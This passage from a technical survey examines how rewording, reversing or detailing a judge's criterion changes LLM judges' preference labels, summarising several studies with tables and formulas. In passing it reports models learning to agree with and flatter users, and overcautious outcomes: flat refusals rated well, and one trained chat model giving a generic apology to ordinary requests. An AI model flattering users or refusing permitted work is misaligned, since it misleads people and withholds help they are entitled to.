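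A model trained on different principles can behave differently. *Constitutional AI*'s successor, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), compares a model trained on principles from the public with one trained on a developer's established principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two lists differed in content as well as wording, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording either.

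### The same three qualities in a different order

The two principles in *C3AI* about being helpful, honest and harmless come closest to a matched pair. They name the same three qualities and share the labels "positive" and "trait" and the ethics group. The judge applied both to the same 300 pairs of responses. The model trained on 58 principles won about 173 comparisons when the principle listed "harmless" first and about 101 when it listed "helpful" first, so the verdict must have changed on at least 72 pairs, or 24%. The model trained on 15 principles shows a gap of 26 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

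The most obvious possible explanation is the order of the adjectives. Judges that use rubrics are sensitive to the order of criteria, and the trained models had learned from safety data. A judge that gave most weight to the first adjective would favour the trained models when "harmless" came first and the untrained model when "helpful" came first.

The appendix suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Six other principles from Anthropic's constitution put harmlessness first, but none is among the ten with the highest win rates, so each had a win rate of 55% or less for the model trained on 58 principles. These principles also contain other criteria, such as not encouraging lawbreaking or immorality, which may have offset an advantage from the first word.

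Position bias can't explain the gap if the researchers shuffled the responses here as they did earlier. A judge that always chose the first response would then give both principles a win rate near 50%, but one is above 50% and the other is below. The remaining explanations are the extra "the" in one version, an interaction between the wording and the worked examples, or a recording error. The version that begins with "harmless" is the only ethics principle in the top ten, so if one of the two figures is wrong, it is probably that one. Kyrychenko and colleagues do not discuss the pair. Testing each order of the adjectives with and without "the" would take an afternoon and settle most of this.

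Until someone does that, the pair is only a strong hint that a small judge can respond differently to wordings that people would consider equivalent. And if two principles with the same coding can differ by 24 points, the framing regression's six-point average difference between loosely defined categories is a poor guide to the effect of any particular rewording.

### The case for prohibitions

*C3AI* gives some support to positively worded principles. Cheng (2026), however, argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should train models mainly on what people reject. This position paper reports no new experiments, and its argument is about the kind of question raters answer.

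To answer "Which is better?", a rater has to combine accuracy, tone, detail, safety and much else. The right weight for each depends on the others and on who is asking. An expert, for instance, wants a shorter explanation than a beginner. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture these dependencies, and that models trained on such comparisons learn easy substitutes, above all agreeing with the user. "What is wrong with this response?" is supposed to be easier to answer. A rater can check whether a response misstates the capital of Germany, for example, without deciding how good the response is overall.

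Cheng also claims that prohibitions accumulate in a way that preferences do not. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible responses and $V_i$ the responses that break prohibition $i$, the responses still allowed after $n$ prohibitions are

$$F_n=\mathcal{Y}\setminus(V_1\cup V_2\cup\dots\cup V_n),\qquad F_{n+1}\subseteq F_n.$$

Each new prohibition can only narrow what is allowed, whereas two preferences can conflict, since A may be better than B in one setting and worse in another. Cheng argues that negative signals are enough, citing work in which models that learned mathematics only from penalties on wrong answers matched models trained with the usual rewards.

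Each added prohibition can shrink the set of allowed responses, but those that remain are not necessarily good. "I can't help with that" breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists and remains in $F_n$ however long the list grows. Cheng relies on the model's earlier training to supply competent responses within the set. That can fail. In HH-RLHF's red-team data, flat refusals did well when workers mainly identified what was worse. Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because declining to answer counts as a wrong answer.

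Prohibitions also become much less useful when a developer turns them into comparisons, because a rule cannot pick a winner if both responses break it or neither does. Many HH-RLHF pairs have a harmful winner, and in those pairs both responses would usually have broken a yes-or-no rule. Cheng's proposal is better suited to labeling single responses.

Much of the apparent conflict with *C3AI* comes from two meanings of "negative". Cheng means violations that a rater can check, such as whether a response contains instructions for making a weapon. The negative principles in *C3AI* are mostly matters of degree, such as which response is "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive" by some audience. "Less harmful" is also a matter of degree, because a rater has to weigh different harms and guess at their likelihood. OpenAI's narrower questions about specific content are closer to what Cheng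 recommends. Cheng also limits the claim to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and would keep positive preferences for helpfulness, creativity and tone.

The two do disagree about what makes a principle effective. Kyrychenko and colleagues count a principle as effective if the judge's choices match people's. Cheng thinks people's choices are part of the problem, because raters sometimes prefer a flattering response to a correct one. Suppose a judge follows a principle against factual errors and rejects a flattering but false response that the human rater preferred. That choice lowers the principle's score in *C3AI*, but for Cheng it means the principle is working as intended.

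This leads to different advice for safety labels. On the harmlessness data, all the principles that Kyrychenko and colleagues single out as strong are worded positively, even though half of that data comes from workers who picked the *more harmful* response. Cheng would replace such principles with a list of specific violations. Choosing between these approaches would require pairs for which experts had established how safe each response was, independently of anyone's preference. The safety benchmarks in *C3AI* don't help, because both trained models learned from a mixture of positive and negative principles.

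### Pairs that reverse with the criterion

A judge that ignored its criterion would still agree with people fairly often, because some responses are better regardless of the criterion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, prevented this by building pairs in which the stated criterion decides the winner.

Each item has a request, two good responses and two criteria. One response wins under the first criterion and loses under the second. Pitis and colleagues give the example of "Why is the sky blue?", with one answer about sunlight and another that begins by asking the reader to imagine a flashlight. The first is better under "Be scientific" and the second under "Explain like I'm five". In an item from the dataset itself, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and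 the other covers the economics of the pizza business.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items, starting from 42,000 requests that had no single correct answer. The researchers told it to pick criteria on different subjects rather than direct opposites, so that both would be reasonable to want. After several rounds of automatic filtering, 10,167 items remained for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers checked 100 items without seeing the answers and agreed with 97%. They also made a second version in which a short scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, implies the criterion without stating it, and agreed with 95% of those.

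Without a criterion, the expected score is 50% for any judge, because whichever response it prefers is right for one criterion and wrong for the other. Suppose a judge follows the criterion on a share $f$ of items and falls back on its default on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a=f+\frac{1-f}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=2a-1.$$

| Judge | No criterion | Criterion stated | Implied share that follow it ($f$) | Scenario only |
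|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before instruction training | 51.8% | 67.9% | 36% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4% | 85.0% | 70% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 85% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 80% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B preference model, ordinary | 51.0% | 86.7% | 73% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B preference model, trained on reversing pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 97% | 96.2% |

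The criterion clearly affects every judge, and larger or better-trained judges use it more. Some of the shortfall comes from the method, because the judges rated each response separately and the researchers picked a winner at random when GPT-4 Turbo gave both the same rating. The last row shows how much a small model can gain from training, though the training items came from the same process as the test items. Kyrychenko and colleagues call their judge Llama-3-8B without saying which version they used, and the two versions differ a great deal in these results.

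These items are deliberately easy once the criterion is known. To test a criterion that goes against judges' defaults, Pitis and colleagues took ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and told the judge that they were looking for *bad* examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the human voters on 72.7% of pairs with no criterion and on 69.8% with this one. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, where a complete reversal would have taken it to 28.0%. A judge can therefore do well when two criteria are both reasonable and still largely fail to apply one that goes against its defaults.

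On ordinary data, stating a criterion made much less difference. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, was 82.4% without a criterion and 82.1% with one suited to each part of the test. On Chatbot Arena, a criterion that GPT-4 guessed from the request and responses raised the judge's agreement with voters from 72.0% to 77.1%. In these pairs, one response is often better under most readings of "better", so a judge with a generic prompt labels most pairs correctly.

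Pitis and colleagues express the choice between generic and specific prompts as a bound on error. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much more valuable one response is than the other under the intended criterion $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the judge's estimate of such a difference, and let $\hat c$ be the criterion the judge assumes. If the judge's overall estimate is $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$, then

$$\left|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right|\le\left|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\right|+\left|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right|.$$

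The term $|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|$ is the error from judging badly under the right criterion, and the other term is the error from assuming the wrong criterion. When the question is "which is better?", the judge must choose $\hat c$ itself. Naming the criterion can remove the second error if the judge follows it.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer judges follow stated criteria well but imperfectly, and the tests do not yet cover the strongest models of late 2026. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, applied the reversing idea to 10,794 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, mostly on creative and everyday requests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of criteria for each pair, one supporting each response. GPT-4.1 picked the response that fitted the criteria 91.96% of the time, close to GPT-4 Turbo's result on the earlier dataset. A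 model trained for the task reached 97.27% with only 4 billion parameters.

Judges from the Qwen3 family did worse when the criteria contradicted the voter's original choice than when they supported it. Pitis and colleagues saw a stronger form of this effect when they asked for bad examples. The trained model had an advantage because it learned from criteria that GPT-4o had written in the same way, and GPT-4o's choice of which response fit them served as the right answer.

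Jia and colleagues also show how much a criterion can change the result when a judge does follow it. They used their trained model to rank chatbots twice, once favoring long responses and once favoring short ones. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a complete reversal.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested judges on 50 principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of pairs correctly, DeepSeek-V3 80.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8% and the small Qwen3-8B 71.3%. The first three scores are partly circular because those models, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, helped set the reference answers, although two people then checked each ranking. The test also lacks pairs whose correct order reverses when the principle changes, so a judge can score well above 50% on general quality alone. An older preference model, built to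 learn one fixed standard, scored 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B. *RLBFF* (2025) avoids the circularity with a test of 487 pairs. For each pair, three human annotators all agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether medical responses met a criterion, then reversed the criterion and asked again about the same responses. The verdict changed on only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. The researchers treat every unchanged verdict as a failure, but some may be correct. For example, a response that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". Asking the judge to compare two responses avoids part of this problem, since it must choose one under either criterion. But this judge was also insensitive to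 changes in the response. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of cases.

A judge's reliability also varies by criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability on a scale where 0.7 is the conventional minimum. On one dataset of chat responses, judges' reliability was 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. On a different dataset, coherence was among the more reliable criteria, at 0.70 or above, so a developer can't assume that a criterion that worked on one dataset will work as well on another.

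## Reversing or rephrasing the question

Rewording a criterion should not change a judge's choices, although switching to a new criterion should change some of them. If the new wording asks for the opposite, such as the worse response instead of the better one, the choices should match the original ones once the developer flips them. The comparisons in *C3AI* could not test this because the principles differed in more than one way at once. Other researchers have changed fewer things at a time.

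### Asking which answer is worse

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, replaced "better" with "worse" in a judge's instructions and inverted the verdict codes, so a judge that found A worse gave the code for a win by B. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged and called the change *goal-reversed prompting*.

They tested it on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and scored a point only if it identified the better answer both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table gives results for judges that first wrote their own answer and then compared the two candidates with it. All three judges date from 2024.

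| Judge | Asked for "better" | Asked for "worse" | Gain, GPT-4o's answers | Gain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71% | 66.23% | +4.52 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14% | 59.43% | +2.29 | +6.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 66.00% | +6.00 | +1.85 |

The first three columns come from 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o and the last from 270 pairs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a minimal prompt that didn't ask for an answer first, the gains on GPT-4o's answers were between 4.3 and 4.8 points. The "worse" wording did better in every comparison, though some gains are tiny, such as Gemini's 2.29 points, which amount to eight pairs.

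Song and colleagues offer two explanations and do not try to distinguish between them. A judge may find it easier to reject one answer, since a single clear error is enough, than to show that the other is better. Alternatively, chat models may lean towards approval because their training rewards agreeable responses, and asking for the worse answer counteracts that tendency.

They cite larger gains on mathematics and reasoning as support for the first explanation, because errors there are easy to verify. Claude's results fit this, with nine of its 21 extra pairs in mathematics, but GPT-4o lost a pair in mathematics and made most of its gain on knowledge questions. They also conclude that stronger judges benefit more, but Gemini, the weakest judge on GPT-4o's answers, gained the most on Claude's.

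The scoring rule suggests a more mundane possibility. If a judge never declares a tie, its score is

$$\text{strict accuracy}=\text{average accuracy over both orders}-\frac{f}{2},$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs on which its verdict depends on the order. If "worse" lowered $f$ by nine points, strict accuracy would rise by 4.5 points even if the judge were no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues think that the reversal did make verdicts more consistent, but they did not measure how much of the gain came from this. A developer who already averages soft labels over both orders might gain less.

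Song and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for creative writing or open-ended chat, where the worse answer can be harder to spot. It is unclear whether the result holds for harmlessness, although a judge labelling finished pairs, unlike Anthropic's red-team workers, would not steer the conversation.

### Contradictory answers to opposite questions

A judge can do well on average under both questions and still contradict itself on individual items. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, measured such contradictions by giving a model a problem with several possible answers and asking it which were correct and, separately, which were incorrect.

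Let $A$ be the full set of answers, $D$ those the model called correct, and $R$ those it called incorrect. The second reply implies that the answers left over, $C=A\setminus R$, are correct. The inconsistency score compares the two sets:

$$\text{PRIN}=1-\frac{2\,|D\cap C|}{|D|+|C|}.$$

The score is 0 when the two sets of answers match and 1 when they have nothing in common. In one example, the task is to find the largest whole number $n$ with $101n^2\le 10{,}000$, and the options run from 7 to 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect. The second reply leaves only 7 and 8 as possible answers, so the score is 1.

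Ahn and Yin used three tasks: MATH, high-school mathematics problems with five answers written by GPT-4; MathQA, college-level multiple-choice problems; and EquInfer, picking the right equation for a gap in a scientific paper.

| Model | MATH | MathQA | EquInfer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38.7% | 38.6% | 42.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 51.3% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.8% | 63.6% | 74.8% | 68.7% |
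| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 61.2% | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| Falcon 40B | 71.8% | 68.7% | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 80.5% | 79.6% |

These rates probably overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. Suppose a model picks the right answer out of five and then names only one of the four wrong ones. The two replies are compatible, but $D$ has one member and $C$ has four, so the score is $1-2/5$, or 60%. Ahn and Yin found that the open models often ignored the requested format or stopped before giving a valid answer, which would also raise their scores. A judge comparing two responses cannot give an incomplete list like this, because naming the worse one settles which is better. GPT-4's score on MATH also tended to fall with fewer options.

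The inconsistency was stable, however. When Ahn and Yin ran both questions five times, no score had a standard deviation above 0.8 points. Replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate", and changing the reverse question to match, usually made little difference, although Mixtral's score on MathQA rose by almost ten points.

Ahn and Yin attribute much of the problem to negation. Across the six models, the mean score correlated at 0.67 with the error rate on a separate test of reasoning about negation. With only six models, unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly about one time in seven. Better evidence is that GPT-4 became more consistent on MATH when the researchers reminded it that incorrect options are "simply the options different from the correct ones". Showing it the reasoning behind each answer also helped.

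The two questions can also be used to check each other. Ahn and Yin accepted an answer only if it passed both. Compared with a majority vote over repeated attempts, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH from 54.7% to 56.8% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 26.7% to 26.0%. Llama 3 8B did far worse when asked only for the incorrect answers, so the reverse question mostly added errors for that model.

### "More" and "less" when the answer is known

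The survey on reward modelling takes its experiment on comparative maths problems from *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025). The paper uses 300 scenarios in which two people spend money, time or some other quantity. The model calculates both totals and classifies the second person's as "more", "less" or "equal". The 14 versions of each scenario differ in whether they contain one of those words, whether the word is in a question or in a hint such as "Person A often spends more", and whether it comes at the beginning or the end.

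For each possible answer, the researchers calculated how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. With neutral wording at the beginning, this error rate for "more" ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Adding a comparative word usually led models to give the matching answer wrongly more often, and the error rate for smaller models was often above 90%. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly under neutral wording, but the error rate reached 94% when the prompt contained the word.

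Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not follow this pattern for "more". It wrongly answered "more" on 20% of opportunities when the question contained "more", on 24 to 31% when it contained "less", and on 26 to 46% with neutral wording. A hint containing "less" raised the rate to between 51 and 58%, possibly because the hint was about the first person and the answer was about the second. If Person A often spends less, Person B presumably spends more, so Sonnet may have followed the hint's meaning rather than its wording.

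Letting models reason freely before answering brought most of the error rates below 30%. The improvement was smaller when they had to put their reasoning and answer into fixed fields. Shafiei and colleagues read these outputs and found that many models had done the arithmetic correctly but described the result from the other person's side. For example, a model might correctly write that Person A spends less than Person B but be marked wrong because the expected answer was "more".

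In these problems, the word in the question is also one of the permitted answers, so a model can repeat it. A judge asked "Which response is less harmful?" has to answer A or B, so it cannot answer by repeating a word from the question. The wording can still influence the judge, but only by making it more likely to choose one of the responses.

### Small judges and the word "harmful"

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, suspected that this had happened to two early model judges. They were testing a way to produce preference labels without a judge. A model writes one response under a description such as "harmless response" and another under "harmful response", and the first automatically counts as preferred. For comparison, they reproduced Anthropic's RLAIF method with the 16 principles from *Constitutional AI*, using LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters as judges.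 These models had been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants.

They trained a preference model on each set of labels and compared its choices with 2,000 human labels from HH-RLHF for each quality.

| Source of the training labels | Agreement on harmlessness | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 7B judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 7B judge, with worked examples | 40.6% | – |
| 30B judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |
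| 30B judge, with worked examples | 57.0% | – |
| Contrasting descriptions, 7B model | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| Contrasting descriptions, 30B model | 55.9% | 66.7% |

One preference model agreed with people's judgments of harmlessness 35.6% of the time. Reversing every choice would raise agreement to 64.4%, so the model had learned something about harmlessness but tended to prefer the wrong response. Its preferences were weak, since it gave the response that people preferred an average probability of 0.492, close to an even 0.5.

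Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which output is "less harmful" may sometimes choose the worse one because it reacts to the word "harmful" and ignores "less". They compare this to treating the prompt as a "bag of words", without grammar. Six of the 16 principles contain the phrase "less harmful", and others mention toxicity or racism to forbid them. If the small model consistently chose the more harmful output under the six "less harmful" principles and answered almost at random under the others, that would be enough to teach the preference model to favour harmful outputs.

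Another possible cause they give is that some of the principles also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. Three of the 16 use the word "helpful". In a further experiment, they replaced the principles with four short ones that asked only for the response that was less harmful, less toxic, more ethical or less offensive. The 7B judge's labels still produced a poor chat model. GPT-4 judged the model trained with contrasting descriptions to be less harmful in 80.3% of comparisons, close to the 84.8% with the original principles. This is some evidence that the conflict with helpfulness isn't the main cause. It also fits the explanation about the word "harmful", since three of the four new principles pair "less" with a negative word.

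The 7B judge also had weaknesses unrelated to the word "harmful". When it relabelled the pairs written under contrasting descriptions, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the automatic labels to the one trained on the judge's labels in 86% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness requests. The helpfulness prompt, "Please choose the response that is more helpful," did not contain the word "harmful". Yang and colleagues did not isolate the word's effect, which they could have done by sorting the judge's labels by principle and comparing "less harmful" with "more harmless" on the same pairs.

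Human raters scored the trained chat models on an eight-point scale, converted so that the two scores in a comparison add up to 9. On harmlessness, the model trained with the 7B judge's labels scored 3.38 against 5.62 for the model trained with contrasting descriptions. Untrained LLaMA scored 3.56 against 5.44 in the same comparison, so the judge's labels don't seem to have made the chat model less harmful. At 30B, the model trained with the judge's labels scored 4.29 against 4.71, while untrained LLaMA scored 3.41 against 5.59. The 30B labels thus appear to have made the chat model less harmful, even though the preference model matched the human labels less than half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the human labels may be wrong or biased, possibly because of the questions the raters were asked.

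Worked examples from Anthropic's own prompts raised agreement at both model sizes, to above 50% at 30B. In GPT-4's comparisons, the chat model trained on the resulting 30B labels beat the contrasting-descriptions model 57.9% of the time on harmlessness but only 43.1% of the time on helpfulness. It had settled into one generic reply. For example, when a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and said it wasn't sure how to help. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which were only about harmlessness, had weakened the principles' emphasis on helpfulness. If so, the examples made the question clearer to the judge but also narrowed the criterion towards harmlessness.

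This evidence is about untuned models from 2023. The judges in the "better" and "worse" experiment did not make the same mistake, since a judge that picked the better answer whenever it saw "worse" would have scored far below 25%.

### Synonyms for "better"

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changes the verdicts of 25 judges, including several released in 2026. The preference part of the benchmark has 130 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, each with a clear majority among human voters. Each pair is judged with two of five templates that ask which response is better. Three of the templates use the word "better", one uses "higher quality" and one uses "stronger".

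The judges also answered each template twice, because a judge can change its verdict on an identical prompt. The measure is the agreement between two wordings minus the agreement between two runs of the same wording. A result of −0.045 means that verdicts agree 4.5 percentage points less often across two wordings than across two runs of the same wording.

| Judge | Verdict changed on repeating | Verdict changed on rewording | Net loss from rewording |
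|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 0.8% | 3.5% | 1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.2% | 3.1% | 1.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.7% | 8.9% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 8.9% | 5.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 10.4% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 15.4% | 13.1 points |

The net loss uses only one order of the responses, so it does not exactly equal the difference between the other two columns. It averaged 4.5 points across the 20 judges that were consistent enough to interpret. The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice, but after allowing for the similarity between judges from the same company, they could not establish that the average exceeded 2 points.

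So for many current judges, swapping one general word of praise for another changes few verdicts, and some judges are barely affected. The average may understate the effect of the adjective, because three of the ten template combinations pair "better" with "better" and change only the rest of the sentence. Each combination also has its own 13 pairs of responses, so the results cannot be used to compare whether replacing "better" with "stronger" changes more verdicts than replacing it with "higher quality". Some of the changes may be formatting failures, because Bellibatlu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as disagreements. About 3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were unreadable.

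Smaller shifts can also go unnoticed when judges only choose between A and B. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points. Grouping the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points. A soft label is more like the five-point rating, since it can move from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the winner. Developers who train on soft labels may therefore see larger effects than those measured from these verdicts.

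The models tested include no OpenAI model and few flagships, and the run for Claude Opus 4.7 ended too early to give a preference result. No one independent checked that the templates mean the same thing. An earlier version of the benchmark got this wrong. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the others, and the researchers had not flipped the answers. Every judge appeared inconsistent to about the same degree, and the researchers withdrew that version after review.

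### Rewording compared with running the prompt again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison far more often. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. The *flip rate*, the share of runs that differed from the majority verdict, averaged 13.6%, but it varied by task. Each judge gave the same verdict in every run on at least eight tasks, and its flip rate exceeded 20% on at least eight others.

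Those runs used a temperature of 1, where a model samples options according to their probabilities. At temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely option, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. Position bias may also contribute, because the 50 runs presented the responses in random order. A judge that always chose the first response would have a flip rate near 50% even if its choices involved no randomness.

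Yagubyan tested wording by running two templates 20 times each on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict differed between templates on two of the ten tasks for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or five of 20 cases in total. Chance alone would probably produce only about one. Elsewhere in the experiment, a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so two independent majorities of 20 should differ in roughly 6% of cases. However, the ten tasks may have included an unusually high share of close verdicts.

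One template told the judge to be impartial, while the other told it to be fair and unbiased and added step-by-step instructions. The extra steps, rather than the synonyms, may have caused the five changed verdicts.

### Telling noise from a change of meaning

Suppose a judge chooses response A with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

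$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2.$$

This is the extra disagreement caused by the wording. It is never negative, so a study with enough data will always detect some effect unless the two wordings produce identical probabilities. The size of the effect is therefore more useful to know than whether it exists.

The formula also explains why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. If rewording moves a judge from 0.55 to 0.45, sampling at temperature 1 adds only one extra disagreement per hundred comparisons, because $0.1^2=0.01$. At temperature 0, the same shift reverses the verdict every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this problem when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that didn't let them set the temperature. The model's net loss on preference questions shrank from 8.1 points to 1.2, yet its verdicts matched less often on both repeated and reworded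 prompts. Developers with access to the judge's probabilities can avoid the problem by comparing $p$ and $q$ directly.

A fuller check changes one thing at a time. In the invented example below, a judge labels 1,000 pairs at temperature 0. The starting question is "Which response is less harmful?" The last column counts the changed verdicts that moved to the more cautious response.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed | Moved to the more cautious response |
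|---|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 20 | 11 |
| Responses in the opposite order | 110 | 53 |
| "Which response is more harmless?" | 45 | 24 |
| "Which response is safer?" | 60 | 46 |
| "Which response is more helpful?" | 310 | 40 |

Repeating the same prompt changes 2% of verdicts, which is the baseline for noise. Swapping the order of the responses changes 11%, more than either paraphrase does. The developer should average over both orders before comparing wordings. Otherwise, a wording that only strengthens position bias will seem to have a different meaning.

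"More harmless" changes more verdicts than repetition does, but the changes go in both directions about equally. Close calls would produce this pattern, and such changes should largely cancel out in training. "Safer" changes only slightly more verdicts than "more harmless", but 46 of the 60 changes are towards caution. If both directions were equally likely, the count would be about 30, give or take 4. The judge evidently treats "safer" as a somewhat different criterion, and a preference model would learn the difference. "More helpful" changes many verdicts, mostly away from caution, as expected for a new criterion.

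Balanced changes don't prove that two wordings mean the same thing. Changes that are balanced on caution could still be lopsided on length, so the developer should also check length, refusals, formatting and any other feature that matters for the model in training.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used a similar design on real data. Five open models, from Olmo 3 7B to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, judged 619 pairs from two benchmarks at temperature 0. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under three criteria, which gave six soft labels per pair. Under the *standard* criterion, judges had to choose the better or correct option. Under the *strict* criterion, a response with any material error of fact or instruction-following was supposed to lose. Under the *evidence-first* criterion, judges had to check facts and instructions silently before choosing the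 better or correct option.

The strict version changes the criterion, because an error that a judge might have weighed against other merits now decides the result. The evidence-first version keeps the standard criterion and adds a procedure, so it should change fewer verdicts if judges follow both as written. Ba and colleagues had the data to test this but do not report separate flip rates for the three criteria. They aimed to predict which majority verdicts were wrong, and combined the effects of order and criterion into one measure of sensitivity.

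That measure cannot identify the pairs on which a criterion changed the winner. It rests on a model of judge $j$'s log-odds for pair $i$ under condition $c$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}}=a_jq_i+b_j+\delta_c+\kappa_{jc}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on the pair, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge follows it, and $b_j$ is the judge's own lean. The condition adds $\delta_c$ for all judges and $\kappa_{jc}$ for this judge, and neither term depends on the pair. A shift of 0.5 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97, so the measure mostly identifies pairs where the preference is close. If the strict criterion reversed a clear preference because one response contained a factual error, the model would treat most of that reversal as noise.

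The combined risk score, which also uses the panel's uncertainty and the mismatch between judges, was still useful for deciding which pairs to send to a person. On LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following, the majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of all pairs but on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk. On one pair from a separate Chatbot Arena set, all 17 judges chose the response that people had rejected, but the verdict was still rated risky because the judges' answers were unusually sensitive to order.

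A low flip rate is reassuring only if the judge's verdicts change when the criterion does, because a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the question would also have a low flip rate. Pitis and colleagues built pairs that can test this, in which a second criterion reverses the winner. On those pairs, a judge that follows its instructions should change nearly every verdict when the criterion changes and almost none when only the wording does.

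## A general question or detailed instructions

If a judge doesn't read "better" the way a developer intends, the developer can tell it what the word means. Developers have tried instructions ranging from the name of a single quality to dozens of criteria written for one request. The results seem to conflict. Adding detail barely changed some judges' agreement with people, raised the accuracy of others by more than ten points, and made some perform worse than they had with no criteria.

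### Short and detailed prompts in 2023

Lee and colleagues gave the largest PaLM 2 model either a short or a detailed introduction and measured how often it chose the same response as people had. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks. The summaries of Reddit posts came from an OpenAI dataset, and the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs came from HH-RLHF.

For summaries, the short prompt used the general question "which summary is better". The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage in a few sentences each, but it left part of the criterion open by adding "overall quality", which could include any other qualities "you feel are important".

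| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with two worked examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

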